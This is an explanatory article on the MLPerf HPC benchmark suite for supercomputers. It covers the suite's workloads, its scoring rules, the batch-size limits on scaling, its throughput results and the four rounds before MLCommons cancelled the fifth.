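# MLPerf HPC: the machine-learning benchmark for supercomputers and its results at the SC conference

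## What did MLPerf HPC measure, and how was a score produced?

MLPerf HPC (high-performance computing) was a suite of benchmarks that measured how fast supercomputers trained machine-learning models for scientific work. It belonged to MLPerf, a family of machine-learning benchmarks run by MLCommons, a consortium of companies, universities and laboratories. Results came out each year around SC, the International Conference for High Performance Computing, Networking, Storage, and Analysis, held every November.

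MLPerf HPC went through four rounds. The first two came out during the SC conference, v0.7 on 18 November 2020 and v1.0 in mid-November 2021. MLCommons published v2.0 (2022) and v3.0 (2023) in the week before the conference, and later cancelled a fifth round for lack of submissions. The first round took the number v0.7 from MLPerf Training, the consortium's older benchmark for mainstream commercial models.

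Linpack, the established supercomputer benchmark, times the solution of a large system of linear equations and involves no machine-learning training. *MLPerf Debuts HPC Training Benchmark with Small but Impressive List of Participants* (Russell, 2020) quotes MLPerf's executive director, David Kanter, as saying that a couple of supercomputing centers had already asked about using MLPerf Training to judge bids for new machines. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory says on its page *MLPerf HPC* that it co-founded the working group that developed the new suite.

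### Training a model to a quality target

A model of this sort is a calculation containing many adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds it examples with known answers, measures how far off its outputs are, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The program makes one update after each group of examples, and the batch size is the number of examples in the group. An epoch is one pass through the training dataset. CosmoFlow, one of the suite's first two workloads, had 262,144 training examples in 2020, so an epoch took 4,096 updates at the baseline batch size of 64 and 512 updates at a batch size of 512.

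The program also periodically tests the model on examples not used in training. The quality target is the result the model must reach on that test. The main MLPerf HPC score, the time to train, is the number of minutes a system needs to reach that target.

Counting examples processed per second would have been simpler, but it can mislead. Larger batches give more processors something to do, yet past a certain size the model needs more epochs to learn the same thing. Farrell, Emani and colleagues (2021), in *MLPerf HPC*, the paper that introduced the suite, split the score up roughly like this:

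time to train ≈ staging time + (time per epoch × number of epochs)

Staging is the copying of data to storage or memory near the processors. The time per epoch depends on the hardware, the software and the batch size, while the number of epochs depends almost entirely on the training method and its settings. In two CosmoFlow entries from 2020, 512 processors in the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku trained on more examples per second than 64 graphics processors (GPUs) in HAL, a small cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. HAL still finished slightly sooner, in 265.59 minutes against 268.77, because its model, trained with a batch size of 64 rather than 512, needed fewer epochs.

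Most entries used data parallelism, in which every processor holds a full copy of the model and takes its own examples from the batch. The processors then combine their proposed adjustments over the network and all apply the same update. A batch of 512 examples can therefore occupy at most 512 processors. Model parallelism raises this limit by splitting the work on each example among several processors. In its largest closed-division entry for CosmoFlow, the Fugaku team cut each three-dimensional example into 16 pieces, one per processor, so 8,192 processors could work on a batch of 512.

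### The four workloads

Each workload consisted of a dataset, a reference model and a target. The targets below come from *MLPerf Training*, MLCommons' results page for the HPC suite.

| Workload | First round | Input | Prediction | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmoFlow | v0.7 (2020) | Simulated dark matter in a cube of space | Four cosmological parameters | Mean absolute error below 0.124 |
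| DeepCAM | v0.7 (2020) | Map from a climate simulation | Type of weather at each pixel | Intersection-over-union above 0.82 |
| OpenCatalyst | v1.0 (2021) | Molecule on the surface of a material | Energy, and the force on each atom | Mean absolute error of forces below 0.036 |
| OpenFold | v3.0 (2023) | Amino acid sequence of a protein | The protein's 3D structure | Local distance difference test of 0.8 |

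CosmoFlow's data came from simulations of how dark matter clumps together under gravity. Each example is a cube of 128 × 128 × 128 cells, with one value per cell for each of four moments in cosmic history. From this the model estimates the density of matter, the strength of its clumping, how early density ripples varied with scale, and the present expansion rate of the universe. The reference model is a three-dimensional convolutional network, which slides small filters across the data to detect local patterns. Mean absolute error is the average gap between predicted and true values. The network can only output numbers between −1.2 and 1.2, so the 0.124 is measured in rescaled parameters, not physical units.

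The CosmoFlow dataset took up 5.1 TB in 2020. NVIDIA's *Tuning AI Infrastructure Performance with MLPerf HPC v2.0 Benchmarks* gives about 512,000 training examples and 9 TB in all, and the company was already staging about 9 TB per model in the 2021 round. CosmoFlow times from 2020 and later rounds therefore cover different amounts of data.

DeepCAM's model labels each pixel of an image as tropical cyclone, atmospheric river (a long, narrow band of moist air) or background. The 121,266 training images measure 768 × 1,152 pixels, with 16 values per pixel. Together with the test images they take up 8.8 TB, compared with about 150 GB for ImageNet, the standard collection for image classifiers. About 95% of pixels are background, so a model that labeled every pixel as background would get most of them right. The benchmark therefore used intersection-over-union, which is the area that prediction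 and label share divided by the area that either one covers. If both mark 100 pixels as cyclone and agree on 90 of them, the score is 90/110, or 0.818, just short of the target. The labels came from TECA, a program that detects cyclones and atmospheric rivers by fixed rules, so the score measures how closely the model agrees with that program.

OpenCatalyst came from research on catalysts for energy storage. The task is to predict two quantum-mechanical properties, the energy of a molecule together with a material's surface and the force on each atom. Its reference model, DimeNet++, is a graph neural network, which treats atoms as points joined by links. MLCommons explained when it added the workload that DimeNet++ models interactions between pairs of atoms and also the angles within groups of three. The model predicts both energies and forces, but the target covered only the forces. This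 workload needed much less storage. Farrell (2023), in *Enabling AI and Analytics on Big Science Data at NERSC*, lists a 300 GB dataset and a model with 1.8 million adjustable parameters.

OpenFold is an open-source reproduction, developed at Columbia University, of DeepMind's protein-folding model AlphaFold2. The local distance difference test compares distances between nearby atoms in the predicted structure with those in the real one, and a perfect match scores 1. The benchmark timed only part of the training. *ScaleFold* (Zhu, Nowaczynski and colleagues, 2024) notes that runs started from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, and aimed at a lowered accuracy target. NVIDIA's *Optimizing OpenFold Training for Drug Discovery* shows how much lower. In NVIDIA's own run of the full initial training phase, the model had to pass 0.8 within the first 5,000 updates, and it took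 50,000 to 60,000 to reach 0.9. An OpenFold score is therefore a poor guide to how long a laboratory would wait for a finished model.

### From a run to a score

A supercomputer consists of many computers, called nodes, which share a large parallel file system. Each node also has its own memory and, on many machines, its own solid-state drives. Reading terabytes from the shared file system in every epoch is slow, and other users are using it at the same time, so teams usually copy the dataset closer to the processors first.

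That copying counted toward the score. At the start of a run, the dataset had to be on the shared file system, and teams had to clear any cached data from the nodes. Teams did not have to clear system-wide caches, which is hard to do consistently on different machines and disrupts other users' work. The clock started when the program first accessed the data, ran through staging, training and the periodic tests, and stopped once the model met the target.

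This was the main difference from MLPerf Training, which lets the data start out on each node's local storage. As a result, the HPC version had "more of a storage element", Kanter said in *MLCommons Issues MLPerf HPC Training Results for Larger Systems* (Russell, 2022).

The rule's effect depended on the workload. Farrell and colleagues found that staging in the first round took anywhere from under 1% to 20% of the time to train. On ABCI, a Japanese GPU supercomputer, staging took 2.2 of DeepCAM's 11.7 minutes, but less than one of CosmoFlow's 34. The share was smaller for CosmoFlow because its data compress far better and the model trains for about four times as many epochs after a single copying step. For OpenCatalyst, NVIDIA loaded the entire dataset into a node's memory in 10 to 15 seconds.

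Teams could also prepare the data in advance. By the 2022 round, CosmoFlow consisted of over a million files, because each example had a 16 MB data file and a separate 144-character label file. NVIDIA merged each pair into one compressed file beforehand, leaving only the copying and unpacking for the timed run. This cut the data read from the shared disks by about 85%.

Tests during training also added to the run time. They took more than a third of the DeepCAM run on a GPU system at NERSC, compared with 4% for ABCI's closed-division entry, mainly because the NERSC program ran them eight times as often.

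Each score was an average of several runs, because training begins from random numbers and shuffles the examples, so the same machine with the same settings can take noticeably longer on one run than on another. The rules required 10 runs for CosmoFlow and 5 for DeepCAM. Submitters dropped the fastest and the slowest and averaged the rest. CosmoFlow needed more runs because its times varied more. Among first-round entries that followed the reference training method, they varied by about 11% from run to run (one standard deviation), compared with under 2% for DeepCAM. The variation came from the number of epochs, while the machines' speed stayed fairly steady.

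Here is an invented example. A machine needs 3 minutes to stage the DeepCAM data and 2 minutes for each epoch, tests included. In five runs the model reaches the target after 23, 24, 25, 26 and 31 epochs:

| Run | Staging (minutes) | Training and tests (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Counts toward the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 46 | 49 | No, fastest |
| 2 | 3 | 48 | 51 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 50 | 53 | Yes |
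| 4 | 3 | 52 | 55 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | 62 | 65 | No, slowest |

The score is the average of 51, 53 and 55, which is 53 minutes. Averaging all five runs would have given 54.6 minutes, because the unlucky fifth run raised the average. If the data had started on local storage, as MLPerf Training permits, the same machine would have scored 50 minutes.

From v1.0 onward submitters could also report a throughput metric, the number of models trained per minute when many copies train at once.

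### Divisions and peer review

MLPerf HPC had a closed and an open division. In the closed division, the model and the training algorithm had to be mathematically equivalent to the reference. Teams could rewrite the code, use a different software framework or do part of the arithmetic at lower precision, but they could tune only a short list of settings. For CosmoFlow, these were the batch size and the learning rates, which control how large each update is. For DeepCAM, teams could also choose between two update methods. In the open division, teams could change the model and the training procedure as they liked, provided they measured quality in the same way.

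Even a small change to the reference could put an entry in the open division. One of NERSC's CosmoFlow entries was there only because it halved the learning rate an extra time after 96 epochs. Fujitsu's open DeepCAM entry on ABCI made a larger change. Partway through training, it stopped updating layers of the model that had little effect on accuracy, which cut the time from 11.71 minutes in the closed division to 10.49 on the same number of GPUs.

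Submitters had to upload their times, all the code used to produce them, a description of the system and the log files. Automatic scripts checked the logs against the rules, and then the submitters reviewed one another's work. Under the general MLPerf submission rules from MLCommons, the review committee could waive a correction if the fault changed performance by less than 2% in total, but the team was expected to fix it in a later round.

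Review also included hyperparameter borrowing. Hyperparameters are the settings people choose before training, such as the batch size. A team that saw a rival's settings during review could rerun its own code with them and submit the new times. Finding good settings can take many trial runs, and a center with a huge machine can run more of them than a center with a small one. Borrowing reduced that advantage and made long private searches less worthwhile.

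The results did not rank the supercomputers. Submitters chose how much of their machine to use and could enter results at several sizes, and scores were not adjusted for size. In the 2020 closed division, ABCI trained CosmoFlow in 34.42 minutes on 512 GPUs, while Fugaku took 101.49 minutes on 8,192 general-purpose processors, about a twentieth of the machine. Steven Farrell, an engineer at NERSC who helped lead the project, told Russell that readers had to consider the system's scale when interpreting each result.

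## Why could the largest machines not put all their processors on one model?

In the first round, in 2020, the teams with the biggest supercomputers trained each model on only part of the machine, while the team with the small HAL cluster used all 64 of its GPUs. Fugaku has 158,976 general-purpose processors (CPUs). ABCI, run by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), has 4,352 GPUs. The table shows some of the entries that Farrell and colleagues analyzed and the share of the machine each one used, calculated from the machine's total size.

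| Workload and division | Machine | Processors used | Share of machine | Batch size | Time to train (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmoFlow, closed | HAL | 64 GPUs | 100% | 64 | 265.59 |
| CosmoFlow, closed | Piz Daint | 128 GPUs | 2% | 256 | 461.01 |
| CosmoFlow, closed | Piz Daint | 256 GPUs | 4% | 512 | 327.01 |
| CosmoFlow, closed | ABCI | 512 GPUs | 12% | 512 | 34.42 |
| CosmoFlow, closed | Fugaku | 512 CPUs | 0.3% | 512 | 268.77 |
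| CosmoFlow, closed | Fugaku | 8,192 CPUs | 5% | 512 | 101.49 |
| CosmoFlow, open | ABCI | 2,048 GPUs | 47% | 2,048 | 13.21 |
| CosmoFlow, open | Fugaku | 16,384 CPUs | 10% | 4,096 | 30.07 |
| DeepCAM, closed | ABCI | 1,024 GPUs | 24% | 2,048 | 11.71 |

ABCI had the fastest time on both workloads. On Fugaku, the returns from adding processors fell quickly. Its larger closed entry used 16 times as many processors as the smaller one but finished only 2.6 times faster.

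### Larger batches needed more epochs

Under data parallelism, a team that adds processors must eventually enlarge the batch. Each epoch then takes less time, but training requires more epochs.

Two closed CosmoFlow entries show both effects. NERSC's Cori and ABCI had the same type of GPU, and in both entries each GPU processed one example at a time.

| | Cori | ABCI |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 64 | 512 |
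| Batch size | 64 | 512 |
| Staging (minutes) | 16.49 | 0.76 |
| Time per epoch, tests included (minutes) | about 6.46 | about 0.337 |
| Epochs | about 54 | 100 |
| Updates to the model | about 221,000 | 51,200 |
| Time to train (minutes) | 364.73 | 34.42 |

ABCI had eight times as many GPUs but got through an epoch 19 times as fast. Part of the difference came from two software changes, a faster data loader and lower-precision arithmetic, which together made training on a single GPU 1.77 times as fast. The total time fell only 10.6-fold because the model needed nearly twice as many epochs. If 54 epochs had been enough on ABCI too, the run would have taken about 19 minutes.

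The number of updates matters because each one starts from the model that the previous one produced, so extra processors cannot run them in parallel. Here an eightfold increase in batch size cut the number of updates only 4.3-fold.

Each example gives a noisy indication of how the model should change, and averaging over a batch reduces the noise. Once the average is fairly accurate, more examples barely improve the update. According to NERSC's user guide *distributed training*, the largest useful batch size depends on this noise and tends to be higher for more complex tasks. The guide's rule of thumb is to keep the batch size below the square root of the number of training examples. For CosmoFlow, which has 262,144 training examples, the limit is 512.

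This is only a rule of thumb, though. For DeepCAM it gives a batch size of about 348, but the ABCI team trained that model with a batch size of 2,048. DeepCAM needed 10 epochs at a batch size of 128 and 24 at 2,048, so a batch 16 times larger cut the number of updates by a factor of about 6.7.

The number of epochs CosmoFlow needed rose sharply just before the batch size reached its limit. Increasing the batch size from 64 to 256 multiplied the epochs by 1.3. Doubling it to 512 multiplied them by another 1.6, so that doubling reduced the number of updates by only about a fifth. At 1,024, the model did not reach the quality target under the closed-division rules. No closed-division CosmoFlow entry used a batch size above 512.

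The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre ran into this problem on Piz Daint. Doubling the GPUs from 128 to 256 cut the time to train by only 29%. The centre's team also said in Russell's 2020 article that the standard deviation between runs grew sevenfold, which made the model harder to train.

### How teams got past the limit

In the open division, the ABCI and Fugaku teams made three changes to CosmoFlow's training procedure:

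- They lowered the learning rate in a straight line during training, where the reference method lowers it in a few abrupt steps.
- They used data augmentation, which adds altered versions of the training examples.
- They switched off dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them.

Farrell and colleagues report a test of each change at a batch size of 1,024, with the target relaxed from 0.124 to 0.15. The model took 67 epochs to reach this target without any of the changes. Switching off dropout cut this to 19, while the new learning-rate schedule (64 epochs) and the augmentation (68) made almost no difference on their own. No single change got the model to the original target, and training with batches larger than 512 required all three.

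With these changes, ABCI's model needed about 98.5 epochs at a batch size of 2,048, about as many as at 512 in the closed division. The number of weight updates fell from 51,200 to about 12,600. The team used four times as many GPUs and finished 2.6 times faster, in 13.21 minutes.

Most of the shortfall came from the network. With 2,048 GPUs exchanging adjustments at every update, each one trained at only 63% of the speed it had reached with 512. The periodic tests, which need little communication, kept 98% of their speed per GPU. The team saw no further gain beyond a batch size of 2,048, because the network became congested and training took more epochs. The faster result also used more GPU-hours, about 451 compared with 293 for the closed entry.

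The Fugaku team raised the batch size to 4,096, which took about 1.4 times as many epochs. With larger batches, the model missed the target even after extensive tuning. At one example per processor, a batch of 4,096 would have occupied less than 3% of Fugaku's processors.

To use more of the machine, the team added model parallelism, in which several processors share each example. CosmoFlow's filters combine neighboring cells, so a processor working near the edge of its piece needs values from the processor holding the adjacent piece. The processors exchange these values within the convolutional layers, in addition to the usual exchange of adjustments. The team split the work only in those layers, so the extra processors did not speed up the rest of the network.

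In the closed division, splitting each example 16 ways made training 2.62 times as fast, about 16% of the ideal speedup. The open entry's four-way split made it 1.98 times as fast, about half the ideal. Using more pieces increased the time spent on communication. Farrell and colleagues thought the method could be improved by having each processor calculate the interior of its piece while waiting for the border values.

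### Staging and memory

Staging was a minor cost for CosmoFlow. On Fugaku it took 0.6% of the 512-processor run and 3.7% of the 8,192-processor run.

The absolute time on Fugaku went up as well, from 1.55 to 3.77 minutes, even though the team used far more hardware. Each of the 16 processors that shared an example received its own copy of the data, so the team had to stage 16 copies. A program that read each part once and passed it over the network would have avoided this.

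Memory made more of a difference, because a dataset that does not fit near the processors has to be read from the shared file system again in every epoch. Piz Daint's nodes have one GPU each and no local drives. On 128 nodes, reading from the shared file system slowed the runs. On 256 nodes, the dataset fitted into the combined memory, and the tests ran 2.67 times as fast as the extra hardware alone would explain. With 1.6 times as many epochs, doubling the GPUs should have cut the time from 461 minutes to about 369, but it fell to 327.

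The slowest closed CosmoFlow entry, at 602.23 minutes, came from the GPU section of Frontera, a supercomputer at the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The nodes' drives were too small for the dataset, so the program read continuously from a file system shared by thousands of people, and the program's speed fluctuated much more than on other machines. Frontera also used a different type of GPU, so storage may explain only part of the slowness.

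Farrell and colleagues concluded that GPU systems ran CosmoFlow efficiently only within a narrow range of sizes. A system had to be large enough to hold the dataset in memory but small enough to avoid the steep rise in epochs.

### Did the rules cap the size of a run?

The Japanese partners blamed the benchmark's rules for limiting how much of their machines they could use. Fujitsu (2020) is a joint press release with AIST and RIKEN, the research institute that houses Fugaku. In it, Satoshi Matsuoka, director of the RIKEN Center for Computational Science, regretted that complying with the first MLPerf HPC rules had kept Fugaku from the kind of overwhelming performance it had achieved on HPL-AI, a variant of Linpack that uses lower-precision arithmetic. According to notes to the release, the teams used only half of ABCI and a tenth of Fugaku, in accordance with the rules.

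An explicit cap on machine size seems unlikely. When MLCommons published the results, it described the rules as those of MLPerf Training with a couple of adjustments, giving the inclusion of staging time as an example. Farrell and colleagues, including Matsuoka himself, write that submitters could vary the amount of hardware in each entry. A cap that allowed 47% of one machine and 10% of another would also be odd.

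The convergence limit fits the evidence better. In a statement that Russell published the day before the press release, the Fugaku team said it had turned to model parallelism because accuracy fell short of the target at batch sizes above 4,096. On ABCI, larger batches stopped saving time once training used half the machine.

The rules held Fugaku back indirectly by requiring every team to train a model of fixed size to a fixed accuracy. Linpack and HPL-AI, by contrast, let the operator enlarge the problem until it fills the machine. Matsuoka's complaint was therefore reasonable, though the restriction was probably less direct than Fujitsu's notes make it sound.

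### Training many models at once

In v1.0, released in 2021, MLCommons added the throughput metric, which let a team fill a large machine without enlarging the batch for any one model. The team trains many copies of the same model at once, each on its own group of processors, and each copy must reach the usual quality target. David Kanter of MLCommons told Russell that very large systems typically run many jobs at once and that the metric was meant to reflect this. The copies also compete for storage and the network, as separate users' jobs do.

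MLCommons defines the score like this:

throughput = number of copies counted ÷ time to train all of them

MLCommons (2021) describes this more fully in draft rules for a sister suite of science benchmarks, which still contained the HPC workloads as placeholders. Under the draft, timing runs from when the first copy of the model starts training until the last one finishes. Submitters choose how many copies to train and how many processors to give each. MLCommons encourages them to use the full machine if they can, and they may not extrapolate from a smaller run.

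Timing stops only when the last copy finishes, so one unlucky run could spoil the score for hundreds of others. Submitters could therefore drop some copies from the count, but the draft required at least 10 to remain for CosmoFlow and at least 5 for DeepCAM.

Fugaku's entry in that round was 648 copies of CosmoFlow, each running on 128 nodes. Together they used 82,944 nodes, about half the machine, with one processor per node. The team stopped there to limit the effect on other researchers then using Fugaku, according to Fujitsu (2021).

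The scheduler could not launch all the jobs immediately, so the team made them wait for one another and start together. To limit the load on the shared file system, only one job read the dataset from it and then sent the data to the rest. In NVIDIA's 2022 entry, each of 512 nodes instead read 1/512 of the CosmoFlow data, and the nodes then exchanged their parts over the network.

The Fugaku team submitted 637 of the 648 copies. Its statement, which Russell reprinted, accounts for the other 11:

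- One copy hung during training.
- Six had accidentally used the same random seed as other copies. The seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, so these were not independent trials.
- Four took a particularly long time.

Only the four slow copies raise a question of fairness. Counting them would have brought the total to 641 models, but it would have lowered the score if the slowest had finished more than about three minutes after the rest. Leaving them out almost certainly helped the score, though the statement does not include their times. The rules allowed this, and the four made up less than 1% of the copies.

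Training the 637 copies took 8 hours and 16 minutes, a rate of about 1.29 models per minute. Fujitsu says this was 1.77 times the rate of other systems, and RIKEN's *Supercomputer Fugaku earns top rank on key machine learning benchmark* (2021) specifies that the comparison is with the closest rival. That implies the rival trained about 0.73 models per minute. Like the time to train, the rate is not adjusted for machine size.

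The rate of 1.29 models per minute is an average over hundreds of copies trained together, not the time needed to train one. BINUS University's *Supercomputers Flex Their AI Muscles* (2022) reports that 512 of Fugaku's processors took 114 minutes to train a single CosmoFlow model in the same round. That is about 970 processor-hours, compared with about 1,060 per model in the throughput run. Training the copies together therefore used little extra processor time per model, even though the clock ran until the last copy finished. But a researcher who needed only one model would have been better off with the 512-processor setup.

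The throughput metric suits work that requires training many separate models, such as trying out different training settings. It does not measure how fast the whole machine would train one large model. At most 128 of Fugaku's nodes trained any one copy of the model, so the run did not test whether 82,944 nodes could exchange adjustments at every update, or share the work on a model too big for one node. The draft rules required anyone submitting a throughput score to also submit at least one time-to-train result for the same benchmark.

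## What did the later rounds show, and why did they stop?

Training times fell sharply in the three rounds after 2020, but the number of teams stayed small. The table gives, in minutes, the fastest closed-division times that the published figures support. Times marked "about" come from applying announced speedups to ABCI's 2020 times.

| Round | Published | Submitters | Systems included | Fastest times |
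|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0.7 | 18 November 2020 | 6 | ABCI, Fugaku, Piz Daint, Cori | CosmoFlow 34.42; DeepCAM 11.71 |
| v1.0 | Mid-November 2021 | 8 | Selene, JUWELS Booster, HoreKa, Perlmutter, Fugaku | CosmoFlow about 8; DeepCAM about 1.7 |
| v2.0 | 9 November 2022 | 5 | Selene, JUWELS Booster, HoreKa, Longhorn, Fugaku | CosmoFlow about 3.8 |
| v3.0 | 8 November 2023 | 6 | Perlmutter, an NVIDIA system with H100 GPUs | DeepCAM about 0.84; OpenFold 7.51 |

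Three generations of NVIDIA GPU produced these times. ABCI used V100s. Selene, NVIDIA's in-house supercomputer, used the newer A100s, as did Perlmutter at NERSC and two German machines, JUWELS Booster in Jülich and HoreKa in Karlsruhe. NVIDIA first entered its H100s in 2023.

### How much of the speedup came from larger systems?

When MLCommons released v1.0, it announced that the best results had improved by a factor of 4 to 7 since 2020, and it credited hardware, software and system scale. NVIDIA reported gains on Selene of nearly 7 times for DeepCAM and 5 times for CosmoFlow.

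The CosmoFlow figure looks high. In 2022 NVIDIA reported a CosmoFlow time 9 times faster than the best of 2020, and in a statement that Russell reprinted, it said it had become 2.1 times faster since 2021. Together these imply a speedup of about 4.3 times from 2020 to 2021, which matches the lower end of MLCommons' range.

The baseline for these figures was also the closed division. ABCI had trained CosmoFlow in 13.21 minutes in the open division in 2020, so Selene's 8 minutes was only about 1.6 times as fast as the quickest earlier run. The comparison is approximate because the dataset used after 2020 was larger.

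DeepCAM allows a better comparison because BINUS University reports both the times and the GPU counts for the German machines. The last row is based on the assumption that the "14X" speedup MLCommons announced in 2023 compares NVIDIA's entry with ABCI's closed-division entry.

| System | Year | GPUs | Time to train (minutes) | GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI | 2020 | 1,024 V100s | 11.71 | 200 |
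| HoreKa | 2021 | 512 A100s | 4.36 | 37 |
| JUWELS Booster | 2021 | 2,048 A100s | 2.56 | 87 |
| NVIDIA | 2023 | 2,048 H100s | about 0.84 | about 29 |

HoreKa finished 2.7 times faster than ABCI with half as many GPUs, so newer hardware and better software must account for all the gain. JUWELS Booster had four times as many GPUs as HoreKa but was only 1.7 times faster.

The 14-fold speedup therefore came from NVIDIA using twice as many GPUs as ABCI had and about a seventh of the GPU time per run. HoreKa had already cut the GPU time more than fivefold by 2021, although on a smaller system, where less time goes to communication.

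CosmoFlow ran into the batch-size limit again. NVIDIA said its 2023 time-to-train entry used 512 H100s and a batch size of 512. The largest closed-division runs of 2020 used the same batch size.

### How much came from software?

NVIDIA's *MLPerf HPC v1.0* lists the software changes behind the company's DeepCAM time in 2021:

- Moving part of the data preparation from CPUs to GPUs made the whole run over 50% faster.
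- Loading the next batch while the GPUs worked on the current one added another 70%.
- Launching long sequences of GPU operations with a single command, a feature called CUDA Graphs, added about 15%.
- Storing the data in a different order in memory added about 10%.
- Letting the network switches combine the processors' adjustments added up to 5%.

Multiplied together, these come to a factor of about 3.4. But NVIDIA measured some of them against the benchmark's default program, and the ABCI team had already tuned its own code in 2020, so software probably contributed a factor of less than 3.4 to the nearly sevenfold gain.

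The CosmoFlow gain in 2022 is easier to explain, because Selene still had the same A100s. NVIDIA found that its staging program had been reading at only a small fraction of the file system's speed. Using more threads and copying the training and test data at the same time cut the total run time by 40%. Merging and compressing the files increased the speed by 7%, and CUDA Graphs increased it by another 15%. Together these changes make the run about 2.05 times as fast, which accounts for nearly all of the 2.1-fold improvement.

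OpenCatalyst improved more. Perlmutter had the fastest time in 2021, using 512 of its 6,144 A100s. In the same round, Argonne National Laboratory's Theta took 256.7 minutes with 129 GPUs, and Piz Daint took 753.11 minutes with 256 older GPUs. In 2022, NVIDIA improved on the best 2021 score by a factor of 5.1, also using A100s.

The molecules differ in size, so if every GPU gets the same number of them, those with small molecules finish early and wait for the rest. This wasted 32% of the computing time in large runs. NVIDIA adopted a method that the Perlmutter team had written in 2021 to distribute the work more evenly, and removed most of the communication it required. NVIDIA also merged many of the model's more than 10,000 small operations, cutting their number by over 90%, and eliminated repeated calculations on groups of three atoms.

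Perlmutter returned in 2023 with an upgraded network. NERSC reports that it trained OpenCatalyst 5.3 times faster than in 2021, CosmoFlow 2 times faster and DeepCAM 1.4 times faster, but does not give the number of GPUs used for each comparison. NVIDIA had reached a similar speedup on OpenCatalyst, 5.1 times, a year earlier and had published its code, so software probably explains much of Perlmutter's gain on that workload. The network upgrade and any change in the number of GPUs would also have affected the result.

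### Throughput on Selene and JUWELS Booster

NVIDIA-powered systems led four of the five measurements in the 2021 round. The exception was CosmoFlow throughput, where Fugaku's 637-model run came first.

Selene had the highest DeepCAM throughput, with 256 copies of the model training at once. NVIDIA said in its announcement that each job used 16 nodes, which would require 4,096 nodes in total. But the company's CosmoFlow throughput run that year used 512 nodes of eight GPUs each, or 4,096 GPUs, so each DeepCAM job probably used 16 GPUs on two nodes.

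NVIDIA more than doubled the speed of the DeepCAM run by dividing the reading of the dataset among the nodes. It used the same method for CosmoFlow the next year.

JUWELS Booster trained DeepCAM at 0.76 models per minute on 3,072 A100s. The machine has 936 nodes with four GPUs each (Kasravi, 2025, *MLPerf Training:HPC*), so the run used about 82% of its GPUs. The German team again used up to 3,072 GPUs in 2022.

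Better staging also let NVIDIA train more copies of CosmoFlow at once on Selene. In 2021 the company trained 32 copies on 128 GPUs each, because more copies would have made staging disproportionately slow. In 2022 it trained 128 copies on 32 GPUs each, and staging took 6.7 minutes, down from 10.76.

Storage became a bottleneck again in 2023 because the H100s processed DeepCAM examples faster than the existing program could read them from the nodes' drives. NVIDIA had the program bypass the operating system's file cache, which sped up the throughput run by a factor of 1.8.

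### The first OpenFold times

NVIDIA trained OpenFold in 7.51 minutes in 2023, over six times faster than the benchmark's baseline. NVIDIA says it scaled the model to 2,080 H100s, using 2,048 for training and 32 for the periodic tests.

Large batches reduce OpenFold's accuracy, so the company split the work on each protein among several GPUs. At first, four GPUs per protein were only 1.7 times as fast as one, and eight were no faster than four. The model consists of about 150,000 mostly small operations, and splitting them further left each GPU with too little to do at a time.

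NVIDIA combined many of these operations and changed how the program loaded data. About one batch in a thousand took unusually long to prepare, and every GPU had to wait for it. The new loader set slow batches aside and used them later. These changes made eight-way splitting worthwhile.

Clemson University, the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) and a joint team from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also submitted OpenFold times.

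### How many teams took part?

MLCommons counted participation differently in different years. For v1.0 it named eight submitters and treated Fujitsu and RIKEN as one. For v3.0 it announced eight organizations but listed six entries, because Fujitsu submitted jointly with RIKEN, and HPE with Lawrence Berkeley. If each joint entry is counted once, there were six submitters in 2020, eight in 2021, five in 2022 and six in 2023.

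MLCommons also reported "a 50% increase in participation" for the 2023 round. NERSC's account shows that the 50% refers to results, which rose to 30, so the 2022 round must have had about 20. The number of submitters rose by one. The 2021 round, v1.0, had also produced about 30 results, so the increase only brought the suite back to its level of two years earlier.

Only NVIDIA, TACC and the Fujitsu–RIKEN team took part in all three later rounds. Argonne, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications entered in 2021 but not in 2022 or 2023. Helmholtz AI, the German research group behind the JUWELS Booster and HoreKa results, wrote in 2022 that it looked forward to submitting again the next year, but did not submit in 2023.

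There was little competition between hardware makers. In 2022 every system except Fugaku used NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA advertised 66 times more CosmoFlow throughput per chip than "an alternative offering", which must have been Fugaku's general-purpose processor. Russell noted that the Fugaku team's statement that year was a direct copy of its previous one. He hoped new supercomputers with AMD or Intel GPUs would join. Oak Ridge and Argonne, the two US laboratories installing the largest of these, were not on the 2023 list.

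MLPerf Training drew far more interest than MLPerf HPC. Its v3.1 round, which MLCommons released on the same day as HPC v3.0, had over 200 results from 19 submitters.

### Why did MLCommons cancel the fifth round?

The immediate reason the rounds stopped was that v4.0 had too few submissions to go ahead, according to MLCommons' *October 21, 2024 HPC Working Group Meeting* (2024), which also reports that the working group would close. Its wording is "lack of submissions", so it is unclear whether any team had entered.

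Five days earlier, members of the HPC group had discussed the group's future with MLCommons' Science working group, which had its own scientific benchmarks. According to the minutes from MLCommons (2024), Andreas Prodromou, who chaired the HPC group, said it had tried to make submission easier but could not attract interest. That suggests the paperwork and rules were not the main obstacle.

The discussion turned to what a supercomputing center gained by taking part. Neither the US Department of Energy nor the National Science Foundation required centers to use MLCommons benchmarks, so the benefit was unclear. One participant had spoken to a climate and weather group at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration whose members had never heard of MLCommons. Another said the HPC results were valuable but sometimes hard to interpret.

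Prodromou and Geoffrey Fox, a co-chair of the Science group, called the rapid aging of benchmarks a central problem. OpenFold was the newest workload, but a participant noted that some researchers already preferred ColabFold, another protein-folding program.

These explanations come from the organizers, and the minutes contain none from the teams that stayed away. The cost of electricity probably did not deter them, since HoreKa's compute nodes used 1,127.8 kWh for all the submission runs in 2022, which would cost about $225 at 20 cents per kWh. Staff time was likely the greater expense, because participating teams spent much of their effort rewriting data loaders and tuning code.

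MLPerf Training was also a more attractive place for hardware companies to show large machines. In November 2023 NVIDIA used 10,752 H100s for that benchmark's language-model workload, 21 times as many GPUs as in its CosmoFlow entry that month. Having that alternative may have weakened the companies' interest in the HPC suite, though nobody at the October meetings gave it as a reason.

### What happened to the benchmarks?

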